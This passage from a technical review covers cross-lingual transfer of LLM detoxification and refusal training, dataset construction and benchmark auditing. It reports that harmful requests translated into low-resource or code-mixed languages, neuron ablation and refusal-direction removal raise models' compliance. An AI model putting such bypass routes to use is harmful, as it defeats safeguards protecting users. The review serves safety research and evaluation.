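Here σ is the model's activation function. If a Korean prompt and its English translation produce similar lists, they activate the same neurons. Training that stops the English prompt from activating a neuron should then stop the Korean prompt from activating it too. In mGPT, the 36 neurons were active in many languages before DPO, and their average activation fell in all 17 languages afterwards.

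The team also changed the activations directly, without training. Subtracting a fixed amount from all 36 activations lowered average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. Increasing four of them made the model continue "I want to" with sexual text in English, Chinese, French and Spanish.

A few neurons can raise or lower toxicity in many languages, but this doesn't show that DPO works mainly through them. Yang and colleagues found that it didn't in the models they patched. Li, Yong and Bach don't report a patching test or a comparison with 36 randomly chosen neurons, and they did nearly all of this work on one model with 1.3 billion parameters.

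Another weakness is that the search used an English probe and English prompts, so it could not find a neuron that responds to toxicity only in Korean. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) avoids this by searching separately in each of 13 languages, in two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. The search uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a combination of a few features, each of which ideally stands for one idea. Every feature *f* gets a score for how much more often it fires on toxic text than on clean text:

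$$\Delta_f = P(f \text{ fires} \mid \text{toxic}) - P(f \text{ fires} \mid \text{clean})$$

The ten highest-scoring features partly overlapped between languages, most of all in the middle layers and among European languages. Features found in English also worked as a toxicity classifier in Russian and French, but did worse in Arabic and Chinese and worst in Amharic. The larger model shared more between languages than the smaller one. Languages therefore seem to share features to varying degrees, at least for recognising toxic text. *Qwen-Scope* does not address whether DPO acts on these features.

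### How closely a language matches English inside the model

If shared neurons explain the transfer, it should be strongest where a model represents a language much as it represents English. Li, Yong and Bach measured this with sentence retrieval. They took 200 toxic prompts that exist in every language and recorded mGPT's internal representation of each one. For each Korean prompt, say, they looked for the English prompt with the most similar representation. Retrieval accuracy is the share of prompts for which that turns out to be the translation:

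$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_j \, \text{sim}(\mathbf{h}_i^{\text{ko}}, \mathbf{h}_j^{\text{en}}) = i\right]$$

They calculated this at every layer and averaged the results. Across languages, accuracy correlated at 0.73 with the percentage fall in expected maximum toxicity. The correlation was 0.59 in BLOOM-1.7B, 0.66 in BLOOM-7.1B and 0.78 in Llama2-7B.

Seven Romance and Germanic languages cluster at the top of the mGPT chart, with high retrieval accuracy and large reductions in toxicity. They also share an alphabet, much vocabulary and a basic word order with English, so we can't tell from the correlation which of these matters. We also can't learn much from a gap between two clusters about whether retrieval accuracy can rank the languages within either one.

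Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, repeated the DPO training with the same pairs, using adapters for every model. In the non-English languages, expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.54 to 0.32 in Aya 23, but only from 0.48 to 0.44 in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. They also tested several possible predictors of which languages would benefit most. The table gives rank correlations, with the paper's signs reversed so that a positive number means a larger reduction in toxicity.

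| Model | Share of web text | Sentence similarity to English | Shared tokens | Similar syntax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 23 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| Aya Expanse | −0.04 | −0.47 | −0.24 | −0.13 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1, instruction-tuned | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1, base | 0.44 | −0.08 | −0.14 | 0.09 |

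Sentence similarity predicted how much detoxification in English helped other languages well in the base version of Gemma, but poorly almost everywhere else. In Aya Expanse, the languages most similar to English tended to benefit less.

This is a weaker test of the original finding than it looks, because Neplenbroek and colleagues averaged the cosine similarity between each sentence and its English translation, while retrieval tests whether the translation is closer than all the other sentences. Suppose a Hindi prompt has a similarity of 0.90 with its translation and 0.92 with an unrelated English prompt. Retrieval fails for this prompt, even though prompts like it would produce a high average similarity. They also seem to have correlated the predictors with absolute changes in toxicity instead of percentage changes, and a language that starts out more toxic has room for a larger absolute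 drop. Retrieval accuracy may still predict transfer in these models, but neither paper shows that it does.

### Training text, scripts and the language of the safety data

The share of training text was the most consistent predictor in the table. It also fits the results for mGPT, where Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech had the fewest training tokens of the 17 languages. Czech is an Indo-European language written in the Latin alphabet, so it should have done better if script or language family mattered most. Dutch is closely related to English, but Neplenbroek and colleagues found little transfer to it and suggest that the models had seen too little Dutch text. In mGPT, however, Dutch was among the languages that improved most.

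The evidence is only correlational, and the correlations are modest. With 16 languages as the data points, a correlation of 0.40 would occur by chance about one time in eight. The figures for web text come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, because most developers don't publish the language mix of their training data. That may be why the measure fails for the Aya models, which had extra training in 23 chosen languages. A direct test would train otherwise identical models on different amounts of Hindi text and then detoxify each in English.

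*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports an experiment of roughly this kind, though not about toxicity. It compares models whose training text was between 20% and 90% English. As the English share rose, the overlap between other languages' features and English ones rose from about 77% to 84%. Using mostly English training text therefore needn't isolate English from the other languages inside a model, which might help explain why English training worked in the Llama models.

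Tokenisation is a more speculative explanation. Words in under-represented scripts usually end up split into more and smaller tokens. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a review of 50 studies, state that this weakens refusals and other safety behaviour, but they cite no experiment that isolates it. A related idea is that languages with many tokens in common can share what the model learns about those tokens. The usual measure is the Jaccard index:

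$$J = \frac{|T_1 \cap T_2|}{|T_1 \cup T_2|}$$

where *T*₁ and *T*₂ are the sets of tokens that occur in samples of two languages. If each sample contains 1,000 different tokens and 400 occur in both, the index is 400 / 1,600, or 0.25. *One Form to Transfer Them All* (2026) points out that the raw index can mislead. Rare tokens count as much as common ones, punctuation and stray English lines inflate the overlap, and samples of unequal size bias it. The paper's adjusted version weights tokens by how often they occur and compares samples of equal size.

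Neplenbroek and colleagues used the unadjusted index, which predicted transfer clearly only in the base version of Gemma. Shared tokens can't be necessary for transfer, because detoxification also reached Chinese, Arabic and Korean, which share almost no written words with English.

The language of the safety data could also matter. *Breaking mBad!* (Beniwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned models on 300 neutral sentences in one language at a time, then measured average toxicity across several languages. This was ordinary fine-tuning, without rejected responses. The table shows the change in average toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100. Aya Expanse started at 23.1 and mT5 at 24.5.

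| Training language | Aya Expanse | mT5 |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | −10.4 | −14.7 |
| German | −9.3 | −14.6 |
| Arabic | −2.3 | −14.2 |
| Russian | −0.5 | −14.4 |
| English | +2.0 | −14.7 |
| Chinese | +8.2 | −14.6 |
| Hindi | +9.6 | −14.9 |

The training language determined whether toxicity fell or rose in Aya Expanse, but made almost no difference in mT5. Beniwal and colleagues attribute the pattern to similar scripts and to each language's share of the pretraining text. The English results don't fit this explanation, because English has the Latin alphabet and more text than any other language and so should have been one of the best languages to train in. Training in English raised toxicity slightly on toxic prompts and doubled it on neutral prompts, from 10.5 to 21.0. The dataset pairs toxic and neutral sentences within each language, so the Spanish sentences may have had more suitable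 content than the English ones.

The training method probably matters more than the language here. When Neplenbroek and colleagues fine-tuned Aya 23 on only the preferred responses from the DPO pairs, its toxicity rose from 0.54 to 0.58, whereas DPO on the full pairs lowered it to 0.32. The model evidently also needed examples of what to avoid. If ordinary fine-tuning in English fails to reduce toxicity, that is therefore only weak evidence that English DPO would fail too.

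### Why refusals carry over less well

DPO's effect on toxic continuations seems to transfer between languages more reliably than the survey by Dan and colleagues suggests, at least in the languages studied so far. The survey calls transfer between languages unreliable and concludes that safety methods that work in English routinely do worse in low-resource and morphologically rich languages (those that pack a lot of grammar into each word). That conclusion fits refusals better. In 2023, Yong and colleagues translated harmful English requests into low-resource languages and got GPT-4 to comply 79% of the time, compared with under 15% for high-resource languages. More recent open-weight models have shown a similar gap. *Who Transfers Safety?* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama 3.1 complied with about 6% of harmful requests in English on one benchmark, 30% in Korean and 73%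 in Bengali.

One likely reason is that reducing toxicity requires less of a model than refusing harmful requests does. The prompts in a toxicity benchmark often contain insults, which even a model with a limited grasp of the language can recognise, and the model then only has to make some words less likely. A request for help with a crime may be polite, so to refuse it the model has to understand what the person wants and then give a completely different kind of answer. The measures also differ, because an average toxicity score reflects partial improvement, while a model either complies with a harmful request or doesn't.

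The choice of languages exaggerates the contrast between detoxification and refusal training. Toxicity studies mostly cover languages that Perspective API supports, which are reasonably well resourced, whereas refusal studies often include languages with very little text. This can't be the whole explanation, because Li, Yong and Bach cite earlier work in which refusals transferred poorly even to Chinese. To settle this, researchers would have to train one model for both tasks and test it in the same languages.

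Zhang and colleagues compared how Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 process 802 harmful requests and 1,000 ordinary ones. They examined the attention layers, which move information between words, whereas Li, Yong and Bach found the toxic neurons in the MLP layers. For each language, Zhang and colleagues identified "safety neurons", which mattered for the harmful requests but not for the ordinary ones. They call the safety neurons that a language has in common with English "shared safety neurons".

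Switching off the safety neurons that other languages share with English raised Llama 3.1's compliance with harmful requests in non-English languages from 34% to 41%. Switching off the same number of random neurons had no effect. The shared neurons therefore contribute to safety outside English, but Zhang and colleagues overstate their role by calling them its backbone. Switching off all the safety neurons for each language raised compliance from 30% to 67%, averaged over a set of languages that included English. Most of that effect must come from neurons that a language doesn't share with English, or from the two groups acting together.

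Training on English safety data alone gave inconsistent results. On the same benchmark, average compliance across languages fell from 30% to 7% in Llama 3.1 but rose from 8% to 43% in Gemma 2 9B. Training on translations into several languages worked much better, even for a language left out of the training data. When Bengali was left out, Llama 3.1's compliance in Bengali still fell from 66–73% to 13–15% on two benchmarks. A developer who can't get safety data in the target language may therefore do better with data in several other languages than with more English data. The method also restricted training to English safety neurons, so the mixture of languages may not explain all of the improvement.

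Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, suggest another part of the explanation. They used sparse autoencoders to find features that predict whether a model's answer to a risky question will be harmful, in three models and eight languages. These features were most predictive in the late layers, but the languages shared them most in the middle layers. English was the most isolated of the eight. If refusal is determined in the late layers, after the languages have begun to diverge, training in English could easily fail to affect the others.

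Lemofouet and colleagues describe a study by Wang and colleagues which found that refusals in different languages depend on a similar direction inside a model. Languages could share this mechanism and still differ in how reliably a harmful request triggers it. That would fit the low refusal rates in Bengali, but none of these studies tests this explanation directly.

### What safety training costs each language

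Safety training can also make harmless answers worse, and the loss may differ between languages. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, compared four open-weight models with copies from which someone had removed the direction responsible for refusals. They used 300 harmless questions that look dangerous (how to kill a computer process would be an example) in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. GPT-5-mini then judged which of the two answers was more helpful. The safety cost in language *L* is the probability that the copy without safety training wins:

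$$\text{Cost}_L = P(M_{\text{unaligned}} \succ M_{\text{aligned}} \mid L)$$

In Llama 3.3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, answers lost more usefulness in most other languages than in English. Many of these languages also gained less protection against harmful requests. Refusals explain only some of the lost usefulness. On two of the three sets of questions, the original models refused barely more often than the copies, but their answers were less detailed and less practical.

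Qwen3-32B showed the opposite pattern, with damage to harmless answers of 57% in English and 44% in Arabic. The Arabic figure was lower because the model's safety behaviour often failed to engage outside English, which also meant that it blocked fewer harmful answers.

Removing the refusal direction might itself harm some languages more than others. Yoon and colleagues checked this on ordinary tasks and found similar changes in every language. They also trained two copies of a smaller Qwen3 model on data that differed in only 20,000 examples, which were English safety data for one copy and ordinary instructions for the other. The safety cost was 58% in English and averaged 42% in four other languages. This is good evidence that the Qwen3 pattern is real. It does not confirm the more surprising result, that the safety cost is usually higher in other languages than in English, because that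 came from the other three models.

After detoxification with English DPO, Llama 3.1 more often continued non-English prompts in the wrong language, and the two Aya models wrote less fluently. In one example from Neplenbroek and colleagues, the continuation of a German prompt became polite but switched to English. Such switches could make a method look better than it is, since a German speaker has little use for a harmless English answer. They don't explain the drop in toxicity here, which was about the same whether the researchers counted every continuation or only those in the prompt's language.

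Upadhyaya and Sikdar found that safety features overlap with features for the language of the text in Llama and Qwen, and that removing the safety features can change the language of the answer. That may have happened here, though they did not study DPO. Either way, anyone who measures toxicity in a new language should also record the language and quality of the output.

### Predicting transfer before testing it

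Sentence retrieval requires little enough work to try before a full toxicity study. It needs about 200 prompts with good translations and access to the model's internals, but no toxicity scorer, so it could give a first indication for languages that no scorer covers. A developer would measure retrieval accuracy for languages with known results, fit a line relating accuracy to the reduction in toxicity, and use it to estimate the reduction for a new language from its retrieval accuracy.

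The prediction will be rough. If *r* is the correlation, a straight-line prediction leaves a typical error of

$$\sqrt{1 - r^2} \times \text{the standard deviation across languages}$$

Suppose the reductions vary between languages with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If we predict each language's reduction using mGPT's correlation of 0.73, the typical error is about 10 points. With BLOOM-1.7B's correlation of 0.59, the error is about 12 points, which is not much better than the 15 we would get by guessing the average for every language.

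Even these figures are probably optimistic. A correlation of 0.73 across 16 languages has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.37 to 0.90, and the true uncertainty is larger because related languages such as Spanish and Portuguese aren't independent evidence. Li, Yong and Bach also measured the correlation on languages they had already tested, without testing whether it could predict the result for a new one. A developer with results in several languages can run that check by leaving out each language in turn and predicting its result from the rest.

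A prediction for a language such as Yoruba would need even more caution, because all the languages behind the correlation have at least moderate resources and the same relationship may not hold for languages with fewer. Most of the prompts were also translated from English. Insults specific to one culture may have no close English counterpart, and Li, Yong and Bach did not analyse how well the training suppressed them. A prediction based on retrieval accuracy for translated prompts could easily overstate how much the training reduces such insults.

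The prediction is best used to decide where to test first. Low retrieval accuracy is a good reason to doubt that English training will be enough and to budget for data in the language itself, which Neplenbroek and colleagues recommend anyway for languages with little pretraining text. High accuracy makes a good result more likely but doesn't replace a test. The method has no comparable record for refusals, and toxicity results are a poor substitute. Customers of a commercial system usually can't calculate retrieval accuracy. They can look up a language's share of web text instead, but that was a weak predictor for the Aya models and only a moderate one for the others.

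## Choosing languages and prompts

A team testing a model in Korean or Hindi can translate English prompts by machine, pay people to rewrite them in that language, collect text originally written in it, or use real conversations with chatbots. Translation makes languages easier to compare because each one gets the same prompts. Text originally written in the language is better for testing how a model responds to the insults its speakers actually use. PolygloToxicityPrompts combines translated prompts with text originally written in each language, in proportions that differ between languages, so its best-known finding, that toxicity rises as language resources fall, is hard to interpret.

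### Four sources of prompts

| Source | What it keeps | What it loses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | The same items in every language | Slang, idiom and sometimes the insult itself | Low |
| Transcreation | Roughly the same items, with their force | Exact equivalence between languages | Hours of skilled work per language |
| Text found in the language | Natural wording and local insults | Matching topics across languages | Low per prompt, but needs a scorer to find toxic text |
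| Real user conversations | What people ask chatbots | Most languages other than English | Privacy checks and heavy filtering |

Machine translation is the most common way to produce prompts in other languages. In *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) examined 51 multilingual benchmarks of all kinds, containing 242 datasets. Counting each language in each dataset separately, they found that 56% of the material was translated from English, 36% was written from scratch by native speakers, and the rest was partly adapted.

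Translation can weaken an insult, remove it or add one. Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, describe a team that asked ChatGPT to translate unsafe text. ChatGPT refused to translate some of it and toned down other parts, so the team switched to a commercial translation service. In another benchmark, the translation error rate fell from 71% to 12% in Bengali and from 36% to 3% in Malay after a language model rewrote the translations and people corrected them.

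Translation errors are hard to spot in the results. If translation softens the Bengali prompts, the model's Bengali output will probably be milder too, and the results will look like those of a model that produces little toxic text in Bengali.

*Omnilingual MT* (2026) offers a way to check for added toxicity. A classifier scores the original and the translation, but its scores may run higher in one language than another even for harmless text. The method therefore subtracts the classifier's average score on harmless sentences in each language:

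$$\Delta = (z_{\text{target}} - \mu_{\text{target}}) - (z_{\text{source}} - \mu_{\text{source}})$$

Here *z* is the classifier's raw score for a text and μ is the average score for harmless sentences in that language. Suppose an original scores −3 and its translation −1, while harmless sentences average −4 in the first language and −2 in the second. Both texts are one point above their baseline, so the translation has added no toxicity. The method counts only translations that the classifier scores as at least somewhat toxic, which suits a translation service worried about inserting insults. Anyone building a toxicity benchmark should also look for large negative values, where the translation has lost an insult.

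Newer translation pipelines check and repair their own output. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, used one to translate seven sets of test items into 11 languages. In the two subsets that needed repair, they obtained 99.94% of the intended translations. That figure measures completeness, and a complete set can still contain softened insults. Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation?*, tested three large models in Indian languages and concluded that translated benchmarks are a necessary but insufficient first step.

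Transcreation should preserve more of a prompt's force, but it costs more. RTP-LX, which covers 28 languages, paid its professional transcreators between $19 and $54 an hour. If one person rewrites 20 prompts an hour, 1,000 prompts cost between $950 and $2,700 per language before any checking. The results also depend on the rewriters' judgement, since one may choose a harsher insult than another. A method described as cultural adaptation may also involve little rewriting. For one dataset that Mustafa and Wu reviewed, it consisted of replacing details such as the US social security number with India's Aadhaar number and then translating by machine.

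Real conversations are the closest match to what a chatbot's users will type, but public collections are mostly in English and contain few toxic requests. Dan and colleagues list an English set of 2,546 prompts selected from a million real interactions. Jain and colleagues had to machine-translate a sample of messages from WildChat, a collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT, to use it in other languages. A company with a working product may do better with its own logs, if its users have agreed to that.

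### Building PolygloToxicityPrompts

Jain and colleagues wanted toxic text that people had written in each of the 17 languages Perspective API supports. They collected over 100 million documents from mC4, a multilingual collection of web pages, and The Pile, another large text collection, and scored them with Perspective API. For each language they aimed to take 6,250 documents from each quarter of the toxicity scale, or 25,000 per language and 425,000 in total. To make the prompts, they cut each document in half by character, because languages such as Japanese don't put spaces between words.

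Toxic documents were extremely scarce in nine languages: Arabic, Czech, Dutch, French, Indonesian, Italian, Korean, Polish and Swedish. The mC4 dataset already excluded every page containing a word from a list of obscene terms. In a sample of five million documents, fewer than 500 (less than 0.01%) were toxic, but the upper half of the toxicity scale required 12,500 per language.

To fill the gap, the team machine-translated toxic documents into the nine languages, which produced about 70,000 prompts. These make up 16.8% of the whole dataset and, on average, about 31% of the prompts in those nine languages. If the translations all belong in the upper half of the toxicity scale, they make up over 60% of the toxic prompts in those languages.

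Jain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.725 between the toxicity scores of the originals and the translations. They took this as a sign that a small amount of translated text needn't be a problem. But a correlation of 0.725 means that the original's score accounts for only about half of the variation in the translation's score (0.725² is 0.53). The correlation also wouldn't reveal a uniform shift. If every translation scored 0.2 lower than its original, the correlation would still be 1. The average difference in each language would be more informative.

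The word list probably affected the other languages too, since the toxic pages left in mC4 were those whose insults weren't on it. For English, though, the team also used a part of The Pile that had been scored with the same list, so the English prompts probably contain more ordinary swear words than the others. Perspective API also affected the selection, because a document full of insults it doesn't detect would have been grouped with the harmless ones.

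Most of the unsafe English prompts are about sex. Llama Guard, a classifier for unsafe content, flagged about 8,300 of the English prompts, 7,823 of them for sexual content and 351 for violence and hate. Llama Guard is worse than Perspective API at spotting plain insults, so the true mix is less lopsided. Still, a researcher interested mainly in hate speech should look for a different set or select from this one.

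Three multilingual models produced more toxic text from these prompts than from RTP-LX or the translated WildChat messages. This could be because the prompts are longer, as Jain and colleagues suggest, or because developers have tuned their models on requests like those in WildChat. The three sets differ in too many ways to tell from this comparison. Eliciting more toxic text makes a benchmark better only if its prompts resemble those the model will receive in use.

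### Does toxicity rise as resources fall?

The team tested 62 models on a sample of 5,000 prompts per language, but tested only GPT-3.5-Turbo, Aya 101 and five sizes of bloomz on all 17 languages. The table shows results for four of these seven models, with the languages grouped by how much data exists for them.

| Model | Average toxicity: high → medium → low resource | Toxicity probability: high → medium → low resource |
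|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.197 → 0.207 → 0.216 | 0.264 → 0.287 → 0.271 |
| Aya 101 | 0.179 → 0.203 → 0.212 | 0.340 → 0.350 → 0.394 |
| bloomz-560m | 0.142 → 0.157 → 0.163 | 0.272 → 0.239 → 0.311 |
| bloomz-7b1 | 0.182 → 0.169 → 0.222 | 0.342 → 0.289 → 0.416 |

The low-resource group scores higher than the high-resource group in every row, on both measures. Only Aya 101's scores rise steadily from the high-resource to the low-resource group on both. GPT-3.5-Turbo's average toxicity rises by only 0.019 in total, or about 0.09 standard deviations, and its toxicity probability is highest in the medium group.

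The make-up of the groups is a bigger problem. The results for individual models list German, English, Spanish, French, Chinese and Japanese in the high group and Hindi, Italian, Dutch, Portuguese and Russian in the medium one. That leaves Arabic, Czech, Indonesian, Korean, Polish and Swedish for the low group. None of these six is short of text by world standards, and all of them had translated toxic prompts. In the high group, only French did. The higher scores in the low-resource languages could therefore be due to either the source of the prompts or the languages' resources. Scoring the found and translated prompts separately would help distinguish the two explanations.

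The medium-resource group also contains both extremes, with highly toxic output in Hindi and the least toxic in Russian and Dutch. Jain and colleagues attribute the Hindi result to a lack of Hindi training text and safety data. This is plausible, but their grouping puts Hindi at the same resource level as Russian and Dutch. The differences may also depend on how closely models follow the tone of the prompt. The correlation between prompt toxicity and continuation toxicity was about 0.6 in Hindi, Czech and English, but below 0.4 in Russian, Chinese and Swedish.

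Like bloomz-560m, Aya 101 may look less toxic because it writes less. Its responses average 209 characters, under half as many as GPT-3.5-Turbo's. Length may also complicate comparisons between languages. Responses were limited to 512 tokens, and a model that splits Hindi words into many small tokens will reach that limit after much less text than in English. Scoring only the first 200 characters, for example, would make the comparison between models fairer, but 200 characters hold far more content in Chinese than in German.

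### Model size and tuning

The finding that larger models are more toxic comes mainly from English tests of the Pythia models, which share the same training data and differ almost only in size. Their average toxicity rose from 0.210 at 70 million parameters to 0.312 at one billion and 0.328 at 12 billion, with little change after 2.8 billion. Across base models from different families, the correlation between size and toxicity was only 0.015. Tuned models showed no consistent pattern. The middle size was the least toxic of the Llama 2 chat models but the most toxic of the Tulu 2 models trained with DPO, and the differences were small in both families.

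The choice of preference-tuning method made almost no difference, with average toxicity varying by less than 0.1 standard deviations between models tuned on the same data by different methods. Jain and colleagues suspect that the preference data matter more. They compared two versions of Gemma 7B, one tuned on human preferences and the other on an AI model's. The AI-tuned version was less toxic in English and the human-tuned one was less toxic in other languages, although both had seen only English preference data. The two versions come from different developers, so something other than the source of the preferences may explain these results.

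At least 24 of the 62 models were tested only with English prompts, and many others only with prompts in English and a few Western European languages. The results on model size and tuning are therefore weak evidence about toxicity in Hindi or Korean.

### Newer measurements

These results all date from 2024, and the version of GPT-3.5-Turbo tested is from March 2023. Newer models may show a smaller gap between languages, a larger one or none.

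More recently, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3.1 harmful requests in 12 European languages to test whether it would refuse. The rate of unsafe answers from the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 2.0% in the six higher-resource languages and 18.5% in the six lower-resource ones. The gap was much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model, at 1.6% and 4.4%. Rates also varied widely within the lower-resource group. In the smaller model, the rate for Polish was 2.3%, lower than for Spanish or Portuguese, while Latvian and Slovenian were both around 34%.

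Developers publish little that would help researchers choose languages and prompts. Uppadhyay and colleagues checked 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026 and found multilingual safety results for only four: Tiny Aya, Command A, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Researchers sometimes use only the English prompts in PolygloToxicityPrompts. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026), a study of a detoxification method, used about 1,500 of them.

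### Auditing one language at a time

The share of translated prompts in PolygloToxicityPrompts describes the whole dataset and misleads about a single language. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) is a systematic audit of 21 resources for such problems. It covers 25 language slices, where a slice is the part of a dataset that belongs to one language. Seven are in Hausa, ten in Swahili and eight in French, representing low, middle and high resource levels. For each slice, the team filled in 31 fields and compared the claims in the dataset's description with the methods section and the released files. They sorted the problems into six types.

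| Type of gap | An example from the audit |
|---|---|
| Origin of the text | Experts wrote the English source material of UbuntuGuard, a benchmark for African languages, but not its Hausa or Swahili text |
| Rater agreement | Only six of the 25 slices report agreement between raters for that language |
| Access | TukaBench, a set of harmful requests in African languages, describes 986 Hausa prompts but has released 300 |
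| Types of harm | Text written in the language covers four of six types in French and Swahili, but two in Hausa |
| Reuse | Four Swahili datasets draw on the same pool of tweets |
| Measured quality | Hausa policy texts in UbuntuGuard scored 66.37 for translation quality, below the project's own threshold of 70 |

The UbuntuGuard result is the most informative, because the same process produced the Hausa and Swahili text. The Swahili policy texts scored 93.30. Hausa conversations scored 93.31, so the translation system could evidently handle Hausa and had trouble mainly with formal policy documents. One native speaker checked 20 samples in each language, which is too few to rule out a serious problem. If a checker finds no errors in *n* random samples, the true error rate could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as

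$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

That is 14% for 20 samples and 3% for 100.

Only two of the six types, text origin and access, got steadily worse from French to Swahili to Hausa. Raters agreed least in Swahili, but Swahili had misinformation data originally written in the language, from a project about an election, while French had only translations. A language's resource level is therefore a poor guide to the quality of any particular slice of its data.

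The audit is limited because only one person judged each slice, nobody measured how well a second person would have agreed, and the search for datasets wasn't exhaustive. It also missed a case of the problem it was looking for. It lists the French slice of PolygloToxicityPrompts as text scraped from the web, although French is one of the nine languages with translated prompts.

### Which languages existing benchmarks cover

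A researcher who relies on existing prompts will end up with a narrow selection of languages. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 43 studies found in searches up to mid-2025. The datasets covered 111 languages, but 85% of the datasets included an Indo-European language, while fewer than 11% included a Turkic, Dravidian or Uralic one. On a common six-level scale of language resources, from 0 (almost no digital text) to 5 (plenty of text and labelled data), about 90% of the datasets included a level 5 language and 8% a level 0 language.

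A set of benchmarks can cover many languages but include very little safety testing. The 51 benchmarks in the audit by Uppadhyay and colleagues cover 219 languages, but only about 25 combinations of dataset and language test safety or toxicity, nearly all of them for better-resourced languages. Many languages appear in only one dataset, so nobody can check their results against a second one. The paper reports the share of such languages as 36%, but its count of 48 out of 219 gives 22%.

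Mustafa and Wu found that only seven of 27 safety benchmarks focused on low-resource languages, compared with nine of the ten general-ability benchmarks they reviewed. This suggests that collecting text in these languages is feasible but that safety researchers have done less of it. Mustafa and Wu also found that 18 of the 27 safety benchmarks made no real allowance for dialects or mixed-language text. That count is approximate, because two raters who scored a sample of the benchmarks agreed only weakly on this question (a kappa of 0.21, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Mustafa also advised the team behind the Hausa, Swahili and French audit, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

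### Choosing the languages

If the question is whether a particular product is safe, the first languages to choose are those its users write. The number of speakers matters here mostly as a weight. If *w* is a language's share of users and *T* is its toxicity score, the figure for the whole user base is

$$\bar{T} = \sum_{\ell} w_\ell T_\ell$$

Suppose toxicity probability is 10% in Spanish and 30% in Hindi, and nine in ten users write in Hindi. The simple average is 20%, but the average weighted by users is 28%. The report should still give each language's result separately, because a low average doesn't help users of the language with the higher toxicity.

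If the question is why a finding varies between languages, the selection has to separate the possible causes. In most convenient samples, the languages with little data also have unfamiliar scripts and belong to other families than English, so a low score could come from any of these. Pairs of languages that differ mainly in one respect are more useful:

| Possible cause | Languages to compare | What stays similar |
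|---|---|---|
| Resources | Spanish and Galician | Family, script, much vocabulary |
| Script | Hindi and Urdu | Grammar and everyday vocabulary |
| Family | Swedish and Finnish | Script and, roughly, resources |

No language pair is perfect, and Hindi and Urdu also differ in formal vocabulary, the amount of text available, and the political and religious insults their speakers use. Several pairs of each kind would make a stronger test than one.

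Researchers need to define "low-resource" before they select languages. Some studies use it for languages that make up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, which puts Swahili in the low group. Onuoha and colleagues placed Swahili in the middle group because it has more safety datasets than Hausa. A shortage of web text affects what the model has learned, while a shortage of datasets makes the model harder to test. Mustafa and Wu call these data scarcity and evaluation scarcity, and add institutional scarcity, a lack of research groups and trained raters. Bengali is usually classed as low-resource even though it has about 230 million native speakers. A language that lacks prompts and raters can still be the right choice, but the budget has to cover writing the prompts and training the raters.

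A mixture of prompts usually works best. A shared core of transcreated prompts allows comparison between languages, and a second set of text written in each language covers what the core misses. The two sets should have separate scores, because if a model does well on the shared core but badly on local text, an overall average will hide the poor local result, which is more important.

### Inspecting a slice before use

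An inspection takes a few days per language and can prevent a much more expensive mistake. These steps would have caught most of the problems described above:

1. **Count the prompts.** Download the release and count what is there for the language, after removing duplicates. Search for the same texts in any other dataset in the study, since two datasets built from the same tweets provide only one test.
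2. **Trace where they came from.** Label each prompt as translated, rewritten, found or generated by a model, using the methods section where the files don't say. If a slice mixes sources, report a score for each.
3. **Have native speakers read a random sample.** About 100 prompts are enough to detect common faults. The readers should note whether the text sounds natural, whether a translated insult still works as one, and what the prompt is about.
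4. **Compare the toxicity of the prompts.** A model that continues harsher prompts will usually write harsher text. If the Hindi prompts are more toxic than the German ones, compare the languages within bands of similar prompt toxicity.
5. **Add some unpublished prompts.** Models may have seen older benchmarks in training. Uppadhyay and colleagues found signs of this in 68% of model and language combinations for one old multilingual test, and in none for a recent one. Those were tests of language and knowledge, so the effect on toxicity scores is uncertain. RealToxicityPrompts has been public since 2020, however, and its translations may be affected too.

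The readers should also note which variety of the language each prompt uses. One Swahili dataset in the audit by Onuoha and colleagues has 6,345 tweets that mix Swahili with English and only 211 in Swahili alone. This dataset may be ideal for testing a chatbot in Nairobi but less suitable for testing one that answers formal enquiries. All the Hausa slices use the Latin alphabet, although some people write Hausa in Ajami, an Arabic-based script.

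The language variety used in a prompt can change the result a good deal. Mustafa and Wu describe an Indonesian benchmark on which models that seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe answers much more often in colloquial Indonesian, Javanese or Sundanese. They also cite a study in which mixing languages within a sentence raised the success rate of harmful requests by 46.7% compared with English. The most direct test is to write each prompt in standard, colloquial and mixed versions and compare the scores prompt by prompt, which keeps the subject constant. Many dataset builders use automatic filters to discard text in the wrong language, and these filters can easily discard the mixed-language prompts as well.

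## Deciding what counts as toxic in each culture

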